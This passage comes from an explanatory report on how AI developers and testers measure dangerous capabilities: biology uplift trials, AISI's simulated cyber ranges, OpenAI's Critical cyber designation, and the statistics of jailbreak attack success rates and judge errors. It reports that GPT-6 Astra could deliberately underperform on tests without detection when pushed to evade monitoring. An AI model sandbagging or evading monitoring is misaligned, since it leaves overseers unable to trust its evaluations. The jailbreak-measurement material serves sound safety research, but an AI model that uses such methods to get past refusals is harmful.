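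The trial also had a version of the model-alone condition, in which Mythos Preview worked by itself with software tools. Across five runs, it averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people it assisted. In an older trial, the group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which would suggest that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic says this comparison may not be fair, because the older group had four days to use its 16 hours and the newer groups had three.

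Some of the 2026 trials had weak control groups or none. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to construct catastrophic scenarios, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped, but Anthropic does not report a group that did the same work without it. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. A separate trial on new chemical agents compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet.

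Three people are too few for a baseline. Suppose five of the seven chemists with the model had produced a workable plan and none of the three without it had. Even if the model made no difference, chance would put all five successes in the larger group one time in twelve.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A plan can't show whether its author could carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could do the practical work, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Their 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

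An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no training in laboratory technique. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

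The main outcome was success in all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) achieved this. The published percentages, differences and ratios are enough to determine the number of successes in every row below.

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | With models (of 77) | Difference in points | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
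| Preparatory measuring task | 59 | 63 | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 | 8 | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 5 | 4 | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row includes only nine successes, too few to show whether language models help or hinder novices. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. The 95 per cent interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points for the difference in success rates, and from 0.24 to 2.62 for their ratio. The results are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

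Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The trial rules out the absolute gains expected in each case (21.6 and 15 percentage points), but not the ratios (2.1 and 2.3). The tasks were so much harder than expected that even a doubling would have added only a handful of successes. The researchers estimate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

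*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a better way to read a result like this. Before the trial, someone should name the smallest uplift that would be dangerous, and afterwards the researchers check whether the interval excludes it. The paper's example is a ratio of 5, which Hong's interval comfortably excludes for these novices and these models. The interval also excludes a ratio of 3, but not 2. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on the threshold someone chooses, which is a judgment about acceptable risk rather than statistics.

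Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance, because they chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

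The pooled estimate for the whole sequence of three tasks was a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the figure of 1.42 across the three tasks would give a ratio of almost 3, but this calculation assumes that success in one task is independent of success in the next. If that were true, about one person in the internet group would have completed all three tasks, but five did. The tasks were linked because some people were good at laboratory work in general, and because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

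People with models had a clearer advantage in partial progress. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 volunteers who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with models and 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference. This was one of several comparisons, so it deserves some caution. But a novice who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given sixteen.

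The laboratory results differ greatly from the exam results. Leading models outscored virologists on written tests, and Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of about 3.5 for novices answering questions. In the laboratory, models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the cloning task, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also know too little to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what to do with one's hands. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

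Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they set separate tasks rather than one continuous project. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, practise using the models, or hire someone with experience. The models in the study date from mid-2025. There are trials with 2026 models, but those in the cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 test only written work. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

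### Judging known and novel weapons

A developer has to turn this mixed evidence into a decision before it releases a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which would normally require rare expertise.

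In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for approved users. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had CB-1 capabilities. The evidence was consistent with the model giving specific, usable help that would save even experts substantial time. Anthropic therefore treated the model as having these capabilities and applied the corresponding safeguards.

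The laboratory trial doesn't contradict that decision. It found no significant uplift, but it tested older models. The CB-1 definition also gives no figure for how much help counts as significant. When a mistake could be catastrophic, it makes sense to assume the capability is present until a good trial rules it out. The drawback is that the filters block some legitimate biologists' questions.

For novel weapons, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Its evidence suggested that the model was too weak at developing open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert. But Anthropic also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of success, and that in a few areas it might already be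 able to replace a world-class expert. Anthropic still restricted advanced biology in the public version, and described the remaining risk of catastrophe as low but higher than for any previous model.

Anthropic changed the wording of the CB-2 threshold between April and June. Under the April wording, used for Mythos Preview, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources, make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anthropic admitted then that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general, and said it would probably revise the text. Under the June wording, a model has to substitute for the scarce human expertise that currently holds such a team back.

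Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change, since a threshold that every useful research assistant crosses can't guide a decision. Before Mythos 5 came out, it had also announced that it intended to make the change. But materially improving an expert team's chances sounds a lot like significantly helping it, and Mythos 5 might have crossed CB-2 under the April wording. The "not crossed" results in the two cards are based on different definitions of the threshold.

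The two verdicts also rest on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic had exams with expert baselines and a protocol trial with a control group for known weapons, but it relied heavily on experts' opinions and small groups writing scenarios for novel ones. For Mythos 5, the expert questioning, the uplift trials and the automated tests for known weapons used an earlier "helpful-only" version without refusal training, while the automated tests for novel weapons used the final model. Even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous tasks, though Anthropic thinks this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions. In April, Anthropic had acknowledged that its judgements increasingly relied on subjective assessment rather than on results that are easy to interpret.

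Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about later models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. On 1 September it published a joint card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of its most capable model so far. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic also puts this model in the CB-1 category.

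The reviewers were concerned about CB-2. The newest automated test for it they knew of was from May, and it was very similar to one Anthropic had described in April. They urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run larger trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments. Independent assessment matters because Anthropic sets the threshold, runs most of the tests itself, and has one of its own officers interpret the results.

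## Testing what a model can do in a cyberattack

Cyberattacks are easier to test than the making of a dangerous virus, because the model can carry out the whole task itself on computers that nobody depends on. Testers can't let a volunteer finish making a virus to see whether it works. For a cyberattack, they build a simulated network, connect the model to it and set a goal, such as taking control of a particular machine. They then check the log to see whether the model reached the goal, so no expert has to guess how much an answer would have helped.

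This avoids much of the guesswork in the biological tests, but a simulated network may be easier or harder to attack than a real one.

### From single exercises to a whole network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured their hacking ability since 2023. It began by questioning models in a chat, then moved to harder tests, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In a cyber range, a simulated network, the model must move from machine to machine.

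Capture-the-flag exercises are easy to score. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level ones, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. But each exercise tests one skill in isolation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the move to ranges, also criticised the exercises as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

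A model can pass every exercise and still fail at an attack. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Part of the reason is that small chances of failure add up over many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each but cannot retry, it will finish the attack 19 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it will finish 52 per cent of the time. A small improvement on the exercises can therefore more than double the success rate on a cyber range.

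Some testers now go beyond simulation and use real products on isolated equipment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at three levels. On individual network-attack exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent. On multi-stage scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. On current software and devices with no planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

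Irregular sorted those 226 challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions didn't match the models' results well. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the "Easy" challenges, 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones and 39 per cent of the "Hard" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". A claim that a model has reached a certain level of difficulty therefore needs checking against its results at lower levels.

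Testers usually reduce or remove refusals for all these tests. Otherwise a model that declined to attack would get the same score as one that didn't know how. An attacker may get around refusals with a jailbreak or by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. In July 2026 AISI reported that one open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models, so a test without refusals also gives a rough forecast of what people will soon be able to do without safeguards.

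### Ten attempts at a simulated company

The Last Ones, AISI's best-known range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

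In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also solved AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part, so its failure there was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

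Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true chance of finishing, *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability of exactly *k* successes in ten is C(10,*k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10−*k*), where C(10,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of ten. The exact 95 per cent interval contains every *p* that is reasonably plausible given the result. For 3 successes in 10, its lower end is about 7 per cent, the *p* at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. Its upper end is about 65 per cent, the *p* at which 3 or fewer successes would be equally rare.

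| Model | Range | Runs solved | 95% exact interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |

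The two results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions were equally good, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 about 37 per cent of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent. It did have other evidence of improvement, since the newer checkpoint also solved a range that the older one had failed to solve.

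Even 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 is weak evidence of a difference, because chance alone would put all three successes on one side about one time in five. The average number of steps helps here, although some steps may be much harder than others. A result of 6 of 10 against 0 of 10 is much stronger evidence, because chance would produce a gap that large only about once in ninety times. GPT-5.5's score can change without any change in the model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported an earlier AISI result of 2 of 10.

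For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. If an attacker can try five times, a success rate of 30 per cent per attempt gives him an 83 per cent chance of getting in at least once, and a rate of 60 per cent gives him a 99 per cent chance. Even a rate of 7 per cent gives him about a 30 per cent chance. This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which is true on a test range without defenders but may not be true elsewhere.

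### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a better-protected range called Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Earlier ranges contained a route planted for the attacker to find, but this one didn't. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

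On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated fault cut one run short. The exact confidence intervals for their success rates start at about 74 and 72 per cent respectively. These runs don't show which of the two is more reliable, but they clearly show that both do better on this range than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed only three times, a split this complete against twelve successes would occur by chance less than once in 400 times.

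The five-hour run reported in headlines was the fastest, and it cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

All 23 successes came from runs on a misconfigured network. AISI had intended the models to start outside the protected systems, but the error gave them more access to the inside, though no login credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI described this as an unintended position of "assumed compromise". The intervals describe how reliably the models would beat this network again. More runs on it would not show how they would do on a correctly configured network, so AISI needs to test them on more networks.

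### Effort, budget and the lower bound

A model's score depends on elicitation as well as on the model. The tester chooses the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the scaffold, which is the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The tester also limits the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack gets the same "not solved" score as a model that could not start the attack.

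AISI's tests show how much the token budget affects the results. For one set of narrow tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. It then estimates the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that each model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. The cap makes models comparable over time, and without it the newest ones succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

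AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on the ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had set the cap at 2.5 million, it would probably have recorded twelve failures and concluded that its range had withstood the attacks.

For this reason AISI called its December results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. More tokens, human guidance or better tools could raise the score, as better tools did for GPT-4 Turbo. A model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

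A test score is a lower bound only on what the model can do under the conditions of the test. Three successes in ten don't guarantee a true rate of at least 30 per cent, because the confidence interval extends down to 7 per cent. Some errors also inflate scores, such as the misconfiguration on Zero Energy and contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version.

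Changes left over from an earlier run can also inflate scores. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one model exploited the progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Testers should restore the network to its original state before every run so that they don't credit one model with another's work.

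### What the model adds to a human attacker

A model that can take over a network alone poses a different danger from one that makes a person a better hacker. The Zero Energy runs had no human attacker, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help one. Measuring that uplift requires a control group, as it does in biology.

RAND studied how much the leading chatbots of August 2025 helped people complete cyberattack challenges. Participants included novices and technically skilled people, some with a background in security, and they had eight hours to work. The uplift from AI was not statistically significant, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges even with AI.

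In 2026 Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They gave it simple prompts that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process hung. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what both novices and technical users had failed to do a year earlier.

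That conclusion is plausible, but the second study had no new novices and no control group. The researchers knew how to recognize a hung process and get past it, and some beginners wouldn't. Still, this gap is much smaller than the one in biology, because a novice here has to start the program and leave it running, while a novice with a perfect biology protocol must still do the laboratory work himself.

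For challenges like these, the model's own success rate is a reasonable guide to what a novice could achieve with it, but not to what an expert could. An expert might have solved the challenge anyway, so the model would only save him time. Or he might help the model when it gets stuck, and the two together would do better than either alone. To measure how much a model helps experts, a trial would have to compare expert teams with and without a 2026 agent, on targets hard enough that both groups sometimes fail.

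### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, defines two levels of cyberattack capability, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

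OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, still in development, was Critical. OpenAI acted on this preliminary evidence by tightening the isolation of test environments, restricting network access, extending monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and pausing internal work on the model that didn't meet the new requirements.

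By 1 September OpenAI had decided that the model did meet the threshold, making it the first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Besides the two sets of known flaws, experts had tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a complete attack on the browser that ended with commands running on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

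OpenAI still released the model two days later, but because of the designation, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities at first, with approved defenders to follow. The designation also required safeguards for use inside OpenAI, because the framework treats a Critical model as dangerous even before customers have it. OpenAI accepted that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers must weigh the benefit to defenders when they decide how to handle cyber risk, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills.

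The words "many" and "hardened" in the threshold leave room for argument about how well the evidence fit it. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported success against a hardened browser and operating system. They can both be right if they tested different targets or used different standards for "hardened", but a threshold that depends on the word should define it.

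OpenAI's summary of the designation closely followed the first condition, on finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second, since the models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. In December, AISI's researchers said their findings supported the Critical level for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). This outside support is useful, but it came three months after the decision and was based on a network where nobody was watching for intruders.

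### The missing defenders

The Last Ones had no security team to disconnect a machine, cancel a password or lock an intruder out. It also had no defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI acknowledged in April that it therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It promised ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time responses.

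Zero Energy provided part of this, with automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

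Real networks can also be easier targets than simulated ones. They have forgotten machines, old software and employees who reuse passwords, and Haigh noted that Zero Energy might be more secure than many of them. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Results on the range don't reliably predict any single organisation's risk, since it may have a better security team than Zero Energy, or less secure computers.

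AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This would correct the setup error and show separately how well a model can break in and what it can do afterwards. These changes alone wouldn't add defenders to the test.

Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that these are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Twelve runs of 15 hours would occupy a security team for about 180 hours, and the team would learn how the model tends to attack. Testers would need several teams, and should also have human attackers face them, to find out whether a model succeeded because it avoided detection well or because the defenders were weak.

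## Measuring whether refusal training works

To find out whether refusal training works, testers leave the model's refusals in place, unlike in a capability test, and try to get past them. They ask for things the model should decline, with and without attacks, and count how often it complies. That count depends on what they asked for, how many times they tried and who judged the answers, so it means little without those details.

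### Setting up the test

Suppose the developer of the email assistant has trained it to decline requests for fraudulent letters and wants to know if the training worked. The developer first defines the forbidden behaviour, deciding whether a letter counts if it is too clumsy to fool any pensioner, and whether an answer counts as a refusal if it opens with a warning but then supplies the letter. Answers that warn and then help are common. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models prompts about protein design and found that nine of the 18 leading ones hedged but still helped with the riskiest prompts. A yes-or-no count of refusals misses this. OpenAI checks whether GPT-6 Astra's answers and actions break the company's policies, so the model can pass without refusing.

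The developer then collects requests that the model should decline. Published collections sometimes include harmless ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft looked through 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they thought one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The earlier study had reported attack success of over 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category, but answering a harmless question shouldn't count as a successful attack.

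The developer then attacks the assistant, and it makes sense to send plain requests first. If the assistant writes the letter when somebody simply asks for it, the developer doesn't need a clever attack to know that the training failed. The developer also has to choose a judge, which may be a person, a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or another AI model with written scoring rules.

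The developer runs the test on the model before and after refusal training and keeps everything else the same, including the instructions that the product gives the model. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where those instructions contain safety rules, than through the programming interface without them.

Filters can also distort the comparison. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and concluded that the refusals probably depended on how people reached the models rather than on the models themselves. If a filter blocks the request for a letter, the test does not measure the effect of the training. OpenAI therefore tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the filters it uses in the released product.

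Finally, the developer sends harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, such as one for a letter reminding elderly customers to renew a genuine insurance policy, and counts how many the assistant refuses.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of harmful requests. *S*ᵢ is 1 if the judge counts at least one of the *K* responses to request *i* as a success, and 0 otherwise. When testers try each request once, the ASR is the share of attacks that succeed. When they try each request 50 times, it is the share of requests with at least one success, which is usually much larger.

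Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate, much as a poll estimates how a country would vote. The quantity being estimated depends on the threat model, which they define by a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's information and resources. Testers must also state how they combine several tries into one result.

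On this view, two rates can be compared if they estimate matching quantities and each validly measures its own quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that would not show that the new drug was better.

In one published study, a new attack had a success rate of 89 per cent and an older one had 31 per cent. But the testers collected 392 responses per request for the new attack and kept the best, while they judged the older attack on a single response. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The two percentages therefore don't show that the new attack was better, though it may have been.

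A developer can run into the same problem when it compares this year's report with last year's. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare the scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. To find out what the training changed, the developer has to retest the old version under the new conditions.

### Repeated attempts

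If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time therefore has a 39.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of working at least once in 50 tries.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
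| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

The rate at which refusals fail on a single try understates a persistent scammer's chance of getting help, but it may be the right measure for an accidental harm that each user risks once.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much this choice matters in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. They tested two sizes of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 under 49 settings that affect how much its answers vary, and collected 49 answers to each prompt under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20 per cent under almost all the settings. The rate was much higher when they counted a prompt as a success if any of its 49 answers succeeded, and it rose as the answers became more varied.

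Very different models can have the same average compliance rate of 20 per cent. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. If an attacker makes each request 49 times and counts it as a success when any try works, the rate stays at 20 per cent. If another model complies with each of the 100 requests one time in five, the same attack raises the rate to nearly 100 per cent. In the experiment, more variation reduced the chance of success for many prompts but raised it slightly above zero for others. Even a small chance on each try made a success more likely over 49 tries.

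Repeating an unaltered request can succeed about as often as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova's team sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each and succeeded at least once on 83 per cent of them. The best of 17 published jailbreaks scored 88 per cent against the same model, and most of the others scored below 60 per cent. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. But a developer that reports resistance to jailbreaks should also report how often repeated requests succeed.

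Extrapolating from one try to many is risky because tries aren't independent. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long tasks, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 3 per cent with one try to 8 per cent with five. The formula for independent tries predicts 14 per cent. The model probably never fails in some scenarios and often fails in others, so the extra tries mostly produce failures in scenarios where it had already failed. An attacker who learns from each refusal might succeed more often than the formula predicts. It is therefore safer to measure the failure rate at the number of tries that matters. In its tests with attackers who adapt over several messages, OpenAI counts Astra as successful against *n* attacks only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*.

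### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss a real success or report one that didn't happen. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected reported rate is

sensitivity × *α* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *α*).

Suppose 1 per cent of attacks on a model succeed, and the judge scoring them has 90 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity. The judge correctly flags 90 per cent of the successful attacks, or 0.9 per cent of all attacks. It also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the failed attacks, or 2.97 per cent of all attacks. The reported success rate is therefore about 3.9 per cent, nearly four times the true rate, and more than three quarters of the reported successes are false alarms.

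Such a judge also understates improvement, because it would report a rate of 3 per cent even for a model whose true rate was zero. If refusal training had cut the true rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the reported rate would have fallen from 11.7 per cent to 3.9 per cent, so a tenfold reduction would look threefold.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can estimate the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, this gives (3.87 − 3) / 0.87, or 1 per cent. But when successes are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the false-alarm rate were 3.5 per cent instead of 3, the corrected rate would be about 0.4 per cent. Having people read every flagged answer is often simpler, though it won't find the successes the judge missed.

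The errors matter even more when they differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each of two models. Attacks on both models succeed half the time, but the judge reports 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other, because it misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. Similarly, Claude 2.1, an older model, had a distinctive way of answering safely that two judges often mistook for compliance. Refusal training changes how a model words its answers, so the developer should check the judge separately on answers from before and after training.

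An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models, with 50 requests for each model. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0 per cent) according to a program that looked for refusal phrases, 94 (62.7 per cent) according to a trained classifier, and 4 (2.7 per cent) according to a language model with detailed scoring rules. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 just restated the request, with no refusal phrases and no help.

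For another attack, the language model counted 56 successes and the classifier counted none, so the language model wasn't always the strictest judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels, so they couldn't calculate how often each judge was wrong.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent and its errors are independent, it has a 78 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless answers to the same request. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then have a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 78 per cent. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers to each unaltered request from Llama 2, the phrase-matching judge reported success on every request, while the language-model judge reported success on half. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

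Using several judges can help. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reported failures that at least four of five AI judges had confirmed. If five judges had the error rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, this rule would catch 92 per cent of real successes and almost never raise a false alarm. But AI judges probably share some mistakes, since an answer that sounds knowledgeable but is nonsense may fool all five, so people should still label a sample of the answers.

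### Attacks the model has not seen

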